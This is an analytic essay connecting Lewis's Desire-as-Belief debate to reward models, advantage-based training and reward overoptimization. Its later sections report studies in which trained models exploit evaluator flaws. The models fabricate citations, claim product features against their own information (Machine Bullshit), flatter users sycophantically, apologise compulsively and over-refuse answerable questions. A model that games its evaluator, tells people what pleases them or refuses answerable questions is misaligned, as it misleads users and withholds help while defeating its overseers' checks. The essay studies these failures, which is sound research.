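Hájek and Pettit had already applied a similar idea to the simple thesis by letting Å change with the agent's credences. "Good" is then like "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when.

Lewis complains that this wins too easily. They answer that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that it may not be so easy. If a person's credences take only finitely many values, as seems likely for humans, some degrees of desire may have no matching credence.

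Some forms of consequentialism also supply a principled choice of Å, as does the view that "good" means "I approve of this". Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences, so what "right" picks out changes as those credences do.

This view makes disagreement hard to explain. If I call an answer good, meaning that I approve of it, and you deny that it's good, meaning that you don't approve, we can both be correct. Lewis had raised the same difficulty for conditionals whose meaning depends on the speaker. Hájek and Pettit reply that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that at least one of us has gone wrong, so there is still something to argue about. This helps when people share that assumption, but it seems to make the disagreement about the people rather than the answer.

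They also concede that the thesis they save may not conflict with the spirit of Hume's view. Hume presumably wanted to deny that desires follow from beliefs about a world independent of our desires, and beliefs about what we approve of are not about such a world. Their version still has only two levels of goodness, so the Ann and Bob case refutes it unless they add degrees.

### Causal versions

The nephew example shows why Byrne and Hájek's switch to causal weights blocks Lewis's proof. Before any news, the causal value of Aunt Agatha's death matches the nephew's credence of 0.5 that it would be good. When he learns that she has died, both rise to 0.75, so invariance fails even though the causal value still matches the credence. Schwarz shows that, in general, once an agent has learned A, A's causal value equals the desirability that Jeffrey's formula gave it beforehand, which in this case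 was 0.75.

Williams replies by considering agents who know all the relevant chances. On one standard formulation, the causal weights are the chances of outcomes given A, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about those chances. An agent who knows the chances has no such uncertainty, so the chance of Å given A must equal the chance of Å. This equality is Independence with chances in place of credences. Williams then supposes that the chances change as if by conditionalizing on "A or Å", which breaks the equality just as the colleague's remark did.

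Independence always holds in one formulation. This formulation takes Å to mean "if A were true, G would be true", where G is a fixed proposition about goodness, and weights each outcome by the agent's credence that it would happen if A were true. Independence holds because supposing A a second time adds nothing.

Williams objects that this formulation leads to terrible decisions. Imagine a game in which the devil tosses a fair coin a billion times. If every toss lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. Some leading theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, imply that if someone tossed the coin a billion times, it would not land heads every time. An agent who used this formulation would then give hell no weight and play for the extra sweet, whereas an agent who weighted outcomes by their chances would give hell a minute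 weight and, if hell is bad enough, refuse.

Williams admits that the example depends on a disputed theory of counterfactuals, and an anti-Humean could adopt a different one. But Williams argues that similar cases will arise wherever the weights differ from the expected chances, and if they never differ, his version of Lewis's proof applies. Causal weights don't help with Ann and Bob either, because the effects of saving both are about twice as valuable as the effects of saving one, while the credence that it is good to save Ann is still close to 1.

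Byrne and Hájek also suggested that Lewis's result may apply only to impossibly idealized agents, or that decision theory may not be able to express anti-Humeanism. The first suggestion is awkward for anyone who treats Desire-as-Belief as an ideal of rationality, because the agents closest to ideal rationality would be unable to satisfy it.

### Which versions survive

Other critics accept the proof but deny that Lewis was attacking the right thesis. Campbell counts Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal among those who think that Desire-as-Belief was never a plausible statement of anti-Humeanism and that better statements escape his proof. Their complaint is easy to sympathize with. In the butter table, the news value of butter fades as the man becomes sure of getting it, but he doesn't come to think that butter is any less good. An anti-Humean may reasonably want desire to match a belief about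 how good something is absolutely, however likely it is to happen. Campbell worries that this strategy reassures anti-Humeans but leaves Lewis's proof as a threat to realism about value.

His own objection is that Independence could never fail if Desire-as-Belief were true. This assumes Invariance, so critics who reject Invariance can't use the objection, and an anti-Humean has to choose between the two replies.

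The Ann and Bob case refutes the simple thesis, V(A) = C(Å), even if Invariance is false. Changing to causal weights or letting "good" vary with the agent's state of mind doesn't help unless goodness also comes in degrees. The thesis that desire is expected goodness remains tenable, although Nissan-Rozen's triviality result limits what one can consistently add to it. The version with unconditional credences, V(A) = Σ i × C(Åᵢ), is tenable only for people who accept that the contents of claims about goodness change as they learn. A reward model could therefore fit the most secure version if its score were an estimate of how good a response is, but a probability of approval, or its log-odds, is not by itself such an estimate.

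## Does invariance hold when the evaluator is frozen and separate from the policy?

Lewis and his critics wrote about people, and no published work seems to apply his result to reward models. The premises for doing so come from the debate about desire and from the mathematics of training. A frozen evaluator avoids the contradiction in Lewis's proof, mainly because it cannot learn the things that would lead to it. This inability is a disadvantage when the policy has information that the evaluator lacks.

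As before, A is the proposition that the chatbot gives a particular response, and Å is the proposition that the response is good, in whatever sense the evaluator's training labels measured. To keep the comparison with credences simple, suppose engineers have already converted the scores into probabilities.

### Scoring a response as given

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response, and its score concerns how people would judge that response if they received it, not how likely the chatbot is to give it. Engineers fit the model to judgments of existing responses, so a well-calibrated score of 0.8 means that people approved of such responses 80% of the time when they read them. The natural reading of the score is therefore C(Å given A), not C(Å).

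A person's credence that an answer is good can change when she learns that the answer was given. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.8 that the scattering answer is good and thinks her chatbot rarely repeats popular mistakes. If she learns that the chatbot gave that answer, her credence may rise to 0.9. The reward model has no comparable credence from before the answer was given, because the answer is already part of its input.

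If we equate desirability with this conditional credence, Invariance follows from the rules of probability. Once an agent has learned A, her credence in A is 1 and her credence in "A and Å" is C(Å given A). Her new credence in Å given A is therefore

C_A(Å given A) = C(Å given A) / 1 = C(Å given A).

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* proves that invariance holds for any conditional credence. The result is simpler for a frozen network, because the same prompt, response and parameters produce the same score however often the chatbot gives that response.

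This reading also avoids Campbell's conflict with Lewis's 1976 impossibility proof. A reward model outputs the conditional probability directly, so no proposition needs an unconditional credence that matches it.

Lewis's objection that the conditional thesis collapses into V(A) = C(G given A) is harmless for a reward model. The chatbot gives exactly one response to a prompt, so G can be "the response that the chatbot gives is good". G also doesn't have to be the same for everyone, since two developers who hire different labellers will have different versions of it. Nissan-Rozen's triviality result still restricts what else we can assume about desires of this form.

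Other evaluators also fit the conditional reading. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes human-trained reward models, AI judges and automatic checkers as functions that take a prompt and a response and return a number.

Invariance is easy to satisfy here because the thesis is already conditional. Lewis's opponents wanted desire to match an unconditional belief that something is good, which also requires Independence, the condition that learning A leaves the credence in Å unchanged.

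### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List describe agents for whom Independence holds and keeps holding as they learn. They pair factual states with evaluative states, and the agent's credence in each pair is her credence in the factual state times her credence in the evaluative state.

Suppose a chatbot has explained the colour of the sky, and the developer's credence is 0.3 that the explanation was brief and 0.7 that it was long. Her credence is 0.6 that brevity matters more than detail to how good an explanation is, and 0.4 that detail matters more. A brief explanation is good only if brevity matters more. Multiplying the credences about length by the credences about what matters more gives her credence in each of the four combinations.

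| | Brevity matters more | Detail matters more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was brief | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| The chatbot gave detail | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

By Desire-as-Belief, the desirability of the brief explanation is 0.6. If she learns that the chatbot was brief, only the first row remains, and dividing it by 0.3 gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. The brief explanation is as desirable as before, and its desirability still equals her credence that it is good. Both rows have the same proportions, so learning which explanation the chatbot gave cannot change her credences about values. Bradley and List prove more generally that Desire-as-Belief and Invariance are consistent for such an agent and stay consistent however much she learns about the facts.

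Lewis's contradiction requires evidence that mixes facts with values, such as the colleague's remark that either the chatbot gave the scattering answer or it missed a good one. This remark rules out one cell of the table, which changes the proportions in one row but not the other. Bradley and List accept that this breaks Independence, but they think it also removes the reason to believe Invariance. If what happens is correlated with what is good, we should expect learning what happened to change how good we think it is.

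Bradley and List illustrate this with the decathlon. Someone who is slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump would prefer worlds in which the high jump counts for more in judging athletes. If he learned that he was going to do well in the 100 metres, he might prefer the opposite. They conclude that learning facts can change how we value worlds, even when each world specifies the correct standard for judging athletes.

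The example is not entirely convincing, because a fully specific world would also include the man's times and heights, and he could value each world by how good an athlete he is in it. Learning his sprint time would then shift his credence between worlds without changing the value of any of them. His preference between standards would change, but Lewis could allow that. But the multiplication result doesn't depend on this example.

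Bradley and List present the dispute as a conflict between three claims that can't all be true: desire always matches the belief in goodness, learning that something is true never changes the desire for it (Invariance), and facts are sometimes correlated with goodness. A Humean gives up the match between desire and belief. An anti-Humean can keep it by ruling out the correlations or by giving up Invariance.

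Bradley and List don't claim that we can always separate facts from values. Many philosophers think the facts settle what is good, so two worlds with the same facts can't differ in value. Bradley and List reply that an agent who doesn't know the correct theory of value can still regard several evaluative states as possible for the same facts. They also think the thesis is least objectionable when it covers only fully specific factual propositions. "The chatbot was brief" isn't specific enough, because even if we had settled every question about values, a brief explanation might suit a child but not a physicist.

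### The frozen evaluator as separate credences

A frozen evaluator and a policy in training have this multiplicative structure. The factual question is which response the chatbot gives, and the evaluative question is which responses are good. The sky example has four evaluative states: both answers are good, only the scattering answer is, only the sea answer is, or neither is. The evaluator's scores of 0.8 and 0.2 fix the total credence in the states where each answer is good. They don't determine how likely it is that both are good, but that doesn't affect the argument here.

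The policy's probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 supply the factual part. Someone whose only evidence was the two networks' outputs could multiply 0.3 by 0.8 to get a credence of 0.24 that the chatbot gives the scattering answer and that the answer is good. After training raises the policy's probability of giving that answer to 0.63, the product is 0.504, and dividing it by 0.63 gives 0.8 again.

For any agent, the credence in "A and Å" is C(A) multiplied by C(Å given A). The frozen evaluator is special because its score for a response stays the same whichever response the chatbot gives and however often it gives it, since policy training never changes the evaluator's parameters. Independence therefore holds by construction, and we can read the score as either C(Å given A) or C(Å). The thesis that Lewis attacked, V(A) = C(Å), and Invariance are then both true of the pair of networks for the whole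 training run.

The mathematics requires only two groups of questions, where the answers to one don't affect the credences about the other. It doesn't require a deep division between facts and values, so it can apply even though "people would approve of this response" is itself a factual claim about people's psychology.

The arrangement achieves this by excluding several kinds of learning:

- **New labels.** If a person reads an answer and reports that it was bad, the report is evidence both about what the chatbot wrote and about how good it was. This is mixed evidence, which can break the product. (Engineers who retrain the evaluator on such reports therefore bring Lewis's problem back.)
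- **The policy's habits.** An observer who saw the policy suddenly favour one kind of answer might suspect that it had found a flaw in the evaluator. For this observer, the fact that the chatbot gave the answer would count against it. It makes no difference to the evaluator's score.
- **Discoveries about the subject.** If a journal retracts an article, answers that rely on it should become less credible, but the frozen evaluator goes on scoring them as before.

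Hájek and Pettit use "epistemically paralysed" to describe the absurd consequence Lewis drew from Desire-as-Belief, that anyone who accepts it can't revise beliefs by the Bayesian rules. Freezing an evaluator deliberately imposes a similar paralysis on one part of a system while the other part keeps changing. The frozen evaluator shows that Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can hold together in a system where neither the policy's behaviour nor the goodness of its answers is certain. But this doesn't mean a fully rational agent could satisfy both, because such an agent should be able to learn from being told that its last answer was bad.

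### Fixed parameters and fixed credences

A network with frozen parameters can still give a different score when its input contains new evidence. In this respect it is like a Bayesian's prior, the credences she starts with. The prior already determines what she should believe given each possible body of evidence, so she can update her credences without changing the rule that takes her from evidence to credences.

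Suppose a response supports its explanation of the sky with a reference to a journal article. Let Å now mean that a person who looked up the reference would approve of the response. The evaluator receives only the text, and its score reflects a credence of 0.8 that an article with such a reference exists. If the article exists, the response has a 0.95 chance of being good, and if the reference is invented, the chance is 0.2. The score is then

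0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80.

Suppose engineers then add a library search result to the prompt showing that no such article exists. An evaluator that used this evidence correctly would lower its score to 0.2 without any change to its parameters.

This doesn't violate Invariance, which concerns only the effect of learning that the chatbot gave the response. The score fell because of a further fact. The two specific cases kept their values of 0.95 and 0.2, and only their weights changed, which is how Lewis thought learning should affect desirability. The example fits Bradley and List's restriction too, because "the chatbot gave a response with this reference" leaves open whether the article exists.

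Some reward models, such as Hong and colleagues', take more than a prompt and a response. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes another, POLAR, which also receives a reference response for comparison. A Llama 3.1 policy trained against POLAR scored 9.0% higher on average than the original policy across 20 benchmarks. The paper credits both the reference responses and an unusual form of pretraining, so the references may account for only part of the gain.

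But a network may respond badly to evidence. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven language models on true and false claims, with and without citations in the prompt. On average across both kinds of claim, adding a citation, real or invented, increased the rate of hallucinated answers. All seven models did worst on true claims with invented citations. Even real citations for true claims raised the rate in six of the seven, by 2.8 to 15.6 percentage points. A real source for a true claim is no reason to say something false, so these models were not updating as a Bayesian would. They were not reward models, but developers usually build reward models and AI judges from similar networks.

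The classic reward model receives no outside evidence, such as library search results, so its credence about a particular response is fixed once its parameters are frozen. This is partly because engineers choose to leave such evidence out of the input.

### A training signal that violates Invariance

The score obeys Invariance, but the advantage (the score minus the policy's average), which usually drives training, violates it just as Jeffrey's theory predicts.

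Let p be the policy's probability of giving the scattering answer. If the scattering answer scores 0.8 and the sea answer scores 0.2, the average score is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), so the advantage is 0.6(1 − p) for the scattering answer and −0.6p for the sea answer.

| Probability of the scattering answer | Average score | Advantage of the scattering answer | Advantage of the sea answer |
|---|---|---|---|
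| 0.50 | 0.500 | +0.300 | −0.300 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | +0.060 | −0.540 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | +0.006 | −0.594 |

As p approaches 1, the advantage of the scattering answer approaches 0, just as the desirability of butter did when the man became sure the shop had some. "The chatbot gives one answer or the other" is a tautology in this example, and by Jeffrey's formula its desirability is the policy's average score. Subtracting the average therefore gives the tautology a desirability of zero.

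The man became more confident because he gained evidence, whereas p rises because training changes the policy. Jeffrey's arithmetic applies to both cases because it depends only on the probabilities, not on why they changed.

Schwarz argued that choosing between a fixed zero and a moving one is a matter of convention, and this is almost literally true in training. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that engineers can subtract any baseline that doesn't depend on the response without changing the average update. The probabilities of the responses must add to 1, so an equal push on every response cancels out. In the sky example, the average push on the log odds of the scattering answer is 0.6p(1 − p), whether we use raw scores or advantages. That is 0.15 when p is 0.5 and 0.054 when p is 0.9. Engineers subtract the average score to make individual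 updates less noisy.

So the average push fades whether it is measured in scores or advantages, although only the scores satisfy Invariance. Both scales describe the same training. But if desirability must equal a credence, only the scores can measure it, because the sea answer has a negative advantage and a credence can't be below 0.

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *SPPO* (2026) applies this to a checker that gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to an incorrect one. With large groups, a correct response has an advantage of about √((1 − p)/p), where p is the chance of a correct response. The advantage is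 1 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.9 and 0.10 when p is 0.99, so this signal fades too, though more slowly.

The same formula holds for scores of 0.8 and 0.2, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. If the probabilities are the same, the policy gets an equally strong training signal for a large improvement and a trivial one. Like best-of-n selection, the normalized advantage leaves out how much better one response is than another, so it is a poor measure of desirability across prompts.

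*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that if all the sampled responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible. For similar reasons, *Learning on the Job* (2025) recommends training on questions that the policy gets right about half the time, because the average size of the advantage is greatest there. In the sky example without the division, the average size is 0.30 when p is 0.5 and 0.108 when p is 0.9. Jeffrey's theory gives the same figures for how much the news of the chatbot's answer would matter on average.

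The comparison with Jeffrey is less exact when engineers penalize drift from the starting policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual practice of including this penalty in the reward. Under the best policy, every response then has the same penalized score. In the earlier example, with the logarithms of the credences as scores and β = 1, both answers have a penalized score of −0.97 when the policy gives the scattering answer with probability 0.63. Their advantages are then zero, although the policy is far from certain to give the better answer.

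### When the policy has information that the evaluator lacks

Desire and belief still match when the evaluator is frozen, but the belief need not be the policy's. The evaluator scores the response with the invented reference at 0.8. The policy's credence that this response is good might be only 0.2, because its network contains enough information to tell that the article doesn't exist. If the policy instead explained scattering and admitted that it had no source, both networks would give that response 0.5.

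If the policy starts out giving each response half the time, training with the logarithms of the evaluator's credences and β = 1 moves it towards giving the invented reference with probability 0.8/1.3, or 0.62. Using the policy's own credences instead, the probability would be 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Training therefore pushes the policy towards a response that is probably bad by its own estimate. The response's desirability matches the evaluator's belief, not the policy's.

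An evaluator would plausibly miss the invented reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that such references are correctly formatted, fit their context and are nearly indistinguishable from real ones until someone checks. Audits of conference papers have found invented references that several expert reviewers missed. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) reports that reward models often give higher scores to polished, confident responses, even false ones. An AI judge wouldn't necessarily help, because it has the same blind spots as the language model it runs on.

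Some evidence also suggests that policies have the missing information. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 study of references in computer science. Language models accurately recalled who wrote real papers but gave inconsistent author lists for papers they had invented. Asking a model several times who wrote a paper would therefore help expose an invented one. This shows that the information is available in the model, but not that the model uses it when writing an answer.

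*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in a simulated shop. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer, who wanted a particular feature, could see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information listed that feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent or left it out. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

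| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. To test whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues also estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. They defined a "Bullshit Index" as 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims, so a model whose claims were uncorrelated with its beliefs would score 1. The index rose by 0.285. They concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about what was true.

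This is close to the situation in the citation example. The policy had a fact that the customer lacked, and training moved its claims towards what would please the customer. But the trained model still claimed the feature less often when its information listed the feature as absent, so that information had some influence. A multiple-choice answer also only indirectly measures what a network believes when it is writing freely.

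Evidence about citations themselves is less direct. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open language models, taken from different stages of training. Asking for citations raised the estimated chance of a fabricated one from 34% to 74% in models that had gone through post-training, which turns a basic language model into an assistant, but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in the basic models. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that considered only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

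An evaluator that counted sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. But Naboulsi does not conclude that reward causes the fabrication, since models that had simply learned to follow instructions might behave the same way. The timing is also evidence against reward as the main cause. Fabrication rose most steeply during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and no reward model is involved, and then levelled off. Base models also cite very little, which partly explains their low fabrication rates.

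### A desire, or deference to an expert

In the citation example, the policy's credence that the response is good is 0.2, but training pushes it towards the response as if that credence were 0.8, and the policy's evidence does not weaken the push. A Humean can simply call this push a desire, since desires often work this way. A smoker can be convinced that another cigarette would be bad for him and still want it. On this reading, Desire-as-Belief is false of the policy even without Lewis's proof, because V(A) is 0.8 and C(Å) is 0.2.

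A defender could again reply that the thesis covers only rational agents, so the smoker is not a counterexample, and perhaps the policy isn't either. But a defender who says this concedes that training against a separate evaluator can make a system act against its own beliefs about what is good.

We could instead treat the two networks as parts of one agent that defers to an expert. A patient who can't judge a treatment herself may adopt her doctor's credence that it will help. Her desire for the treatment then matches her credence, even though the doctor worked it out. Similarly, the evaluator's score could be the whole system's opinion about which responses are good, and training could be how this opinion comes to guide the policy. An anti-Humean could accept this as a belief about goodness that motivates, though the belief and the motivation are in different networks.

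But deference is reasonable only while the expert has taken account of everything relevant that we know. If the doctor gives the treatment a 0.8 chance of helping but doesn't know that the patient is allergic to it, the patient shouldn't adopt the 0.8. She should ask what the doctor would think given the allergy. In the citation example, the evaluator would score the response 0.2 given that the article doesn't exist, so an agent that deferred rationally would end up with the policy's credence. Both networks give the response a low chance of being good if the reference is invented, so they differ only about whether the article exists, not about values.

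A sensible patient would tell her doctor about the allergy, but the policy can pass on its information only by putting it in the response, for example by adding that it could not confirm that the article exists. The evaluator would then score a different response, and the admission would probably lower the score towards 0.2. In this case, training would therefore discourage the policy from supplying the information that would justify deferring to the evaluator.

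The deference reading is more plausible for qualities that are visible in the text, such as clarity and tone, because the evaluator may have all the information about them that the policy has. When the policy has more information, the Humean reading describes the policy's situation better. That doesn't show that the evaluator itself contains a desire for invented references, but we could test this by adding the library search to its input. If the score falls to 0.2, training had been following a belief formed without that information. If it stays near 0.8, perhaps because labellers liked to see references, the score is behaving more like a desire for references than a belief about them.

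## When a policy exploits a reward model's errors, is the reward model mistaken?

In the citation example, the evaluator scored a response at 0.8, although anyone who looked up the reference would probably have disapproved. That score could be a mistake only if the evaluator is a belief, because a desire can go unsatisfied but can't be false.

However, a single case rarely refutes a credence. To find out whether a reward model is mistaken, we need to compare its scores for many responses with a fact about each response.

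A reward model could be mistaken about what the developers want or about what the labelers approve of. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* measures a score's error against what the developers really want. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that such errors have two sources: the reward model can mispredict the labels, or the labels can fail to express what people intended. In the first case, it is wrong about approval. If it predicts the labels well and the responses are still bad, it is right about approval, but approval is a poor guide to goodness.

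### Why high scores tend to be overestimates

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a question, and people would approve of each with probability 0.5. The reward model independently scores each answer at either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability, so its errors average zero. Best-of-n selection then picks an answer scored 0.7 unless all four scored 0.3, which happens one time in sixteen. Because selection favors answers that the reward model overestimated, the chosen answer's score averages 0.675, while its chance of approval is still 0.5.

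Gao and colleagues give a general formula for scores that are the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If quality and noise both average 0 and have the same variance, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5.

An ideally rational forecaster would allow for this by reporting 1.5 instead of 3, because she would know how noisy her impressions were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if each score is the average true reward given all the comparison data, a policy that optimizes the scores earns on average exactly the reward they predict, however hard it optimizes. The proof assumes that the policy's choices carry no information about quality beyond what is in the comparison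 data.

Correcting for noise changes which answer ranks highest only if some scores are noisier than others. If true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an answer that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, while an answer that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6. The correction therefore ranks the lower-scoring answer first.

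Disappointment after selection is therefore a sign that the scores are not fully rational credences, but it doesn't show that they are not beliefs. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, and we would still call her estimate a belief.

### From overestimates to worse answers

Noise of this kind makes the results disappointing, but not worse than before. Under the formula, an answer that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 3. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, further optimization eventually made the answers worse.

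They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of people, because human labels are expensive. It labelled comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized policies against the small models and measured the gold model's score, which rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n selection, the gain followed the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. The researchers chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

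They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A policy can always exploit a bias toward length by writing longer answers, but it has no dependable way to produce noise that raises its score.

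A bias can go unnoticed until training exploits it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the score as a weighted mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose acceptability has a weight of 0.6 and flattery 0.4. A plain answer with acceptability 0.8 and flattery 0 then scores 0.48, while a flattering answer with acceptability 0.6 and flattery 1 scores 0.76. If flattery and acceptability usually went together in the training data, the score would have looked accurate on that data.

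In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the small reward models were wrong about approval, because approval consisted only of the gold model's labels. More labels should reduce such errors, but only slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and in their theory the recommended divergence grows with the logarithm itself. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, therefore only about doubles how far engineers can safely push the policy and raises the predicted gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, not by training policies.

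Failures in actual training runs are harder to classify. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to reward responses containing apologies. The policy apologized persistently, and training collapsed. People presumably don't approve of constant apologies, so this reward model was wrong about what people approve of. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning raised its average reward from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, its answers had more citations and legal jargon. On a larger test, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The reward was a poor guide to correctness, but a reader without legal training might well have approved of the answers.

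### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured calibration on the answers that a policy wrote during training. They calibrated their decision model on 1,024 answers from other language models, froze it, and used its probabilities to train a small policy on mathematics problems. They had reference answers for every problem, so they could check each probability against the truth.

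On 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the decision model had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an AI judge built on the same network. The decision model's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so the policy never learned to inflate the score. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with training on the reference answers.

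The result was worse in a separate run on 1,758 hard problems. The decision model's average credence that an answer was correct was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. This was a mistake by any standard, but the policy doesn't seem to have caused it, since the share of wrong answers that the decision model judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout the run.

A difference in base rates is the likelier cause. About 36% of the answers used for calibration were correct. Evidence that supports a credence of 0.5 at that rate supports only 0.27 if 17% of answers are correct. If so, the credences should be too low when most answers are correct, and they were slightly too low on the full set of problems. A belief can therefore become inaccurate because the world it describes has changed, even if no one exploits it.

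These results call for some caution because Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the decision model, and they ran each experiment only once, with one small policy and only in mathematics.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, found a much worse outcome when they trained an image generator to score well on a frozen copy of its own image-understanding component. In all five runs, the score rose while ratings from a panel of three separate preference models fell. As the generator drifted from its starting point, the rank correlation between the frozen copy's scores and the panel's ratings dropped from 0.76 to 0.18. The images still looked coherent, but they departed from the prompts. For example, a white truck became a van.

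The panel's members are also trained models, so their disagreement with the judge doesn't by itself prove that the judge was wrong. But the generator also did worse on a separate test of following prompts, where its score fell by 7.6 points. On a fixed set of good and bad examples made before training, the frozen judge scored 0.812, the same as at the start, on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance. However, training had changed the generator's outputs, so the judge was now scoring different kinds of examples.

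The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why one judge held up and the other didn't, though it may have helped that the mathematics judge was far larger than its policy. In both, average calibration could hide errors among the highest scores, which matter most for selection. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore measures how true quality varies with the rank of the score, and tests whether this can signal when best-of-n selection should stop drawing candidates.

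An evaluator can also cause a failure when its credence is fine. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if an AI judge's credence in it was above a cutoff and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always received 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, so the researchers also tried stricter cutoffs, up to 0.98.

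The judge gave "Rome" a credence of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, which was below the cutoff, so the answer earned nothing. One policy, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge's credence fell below the cutoff for eleven of those answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former states' capitals that it had answered correctly before training. Training hadn't erased the answers, since the policy got 94% of the refused questions right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

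A credence of 0.96 that Rome is correct is hardly a mistake. The fault lay mostly in how the researchers converted a belief into a reward. If they had used the credence itself as the reward, "Rome" would have earned 0.96, well above the 0.5 for refusing. The judge did give former states somewhat lower credences than present-day ones, but that small difference led to a refusal to answer only because of the cutoff.

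### Sycophancy

A chatbot is sycophantic when it endorses a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive exactly when training makes this more common. For the best policy under the usual penalty,

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(agreement, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Agreement is 1 if the response endorses the user's belief and 0 otherwise. The covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/β), are both taken over the starting policy's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

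Suppose a user says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. The starting policy agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing responses 0.5 higher than corrections. With β = 1, the best policy agrees 41% of the time. If the starting policy agreed only 1% of the time, training would raise this to 1.6%, so the reward model's error has little effect on a policy that rarely agrees to begin with.

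When optimization is weak, only the average scores matter. Under stronger optimization, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 4, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, and training with weaker optimization (β = 4) makes them less common. Training with stronger optimization (β = 1) makes them more common, because the average of exp(r/β) is then 6.4 for agreeing responses and 2.7 for corrections.

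To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added mistaken suggestions, such as a user's tentative guess at the answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

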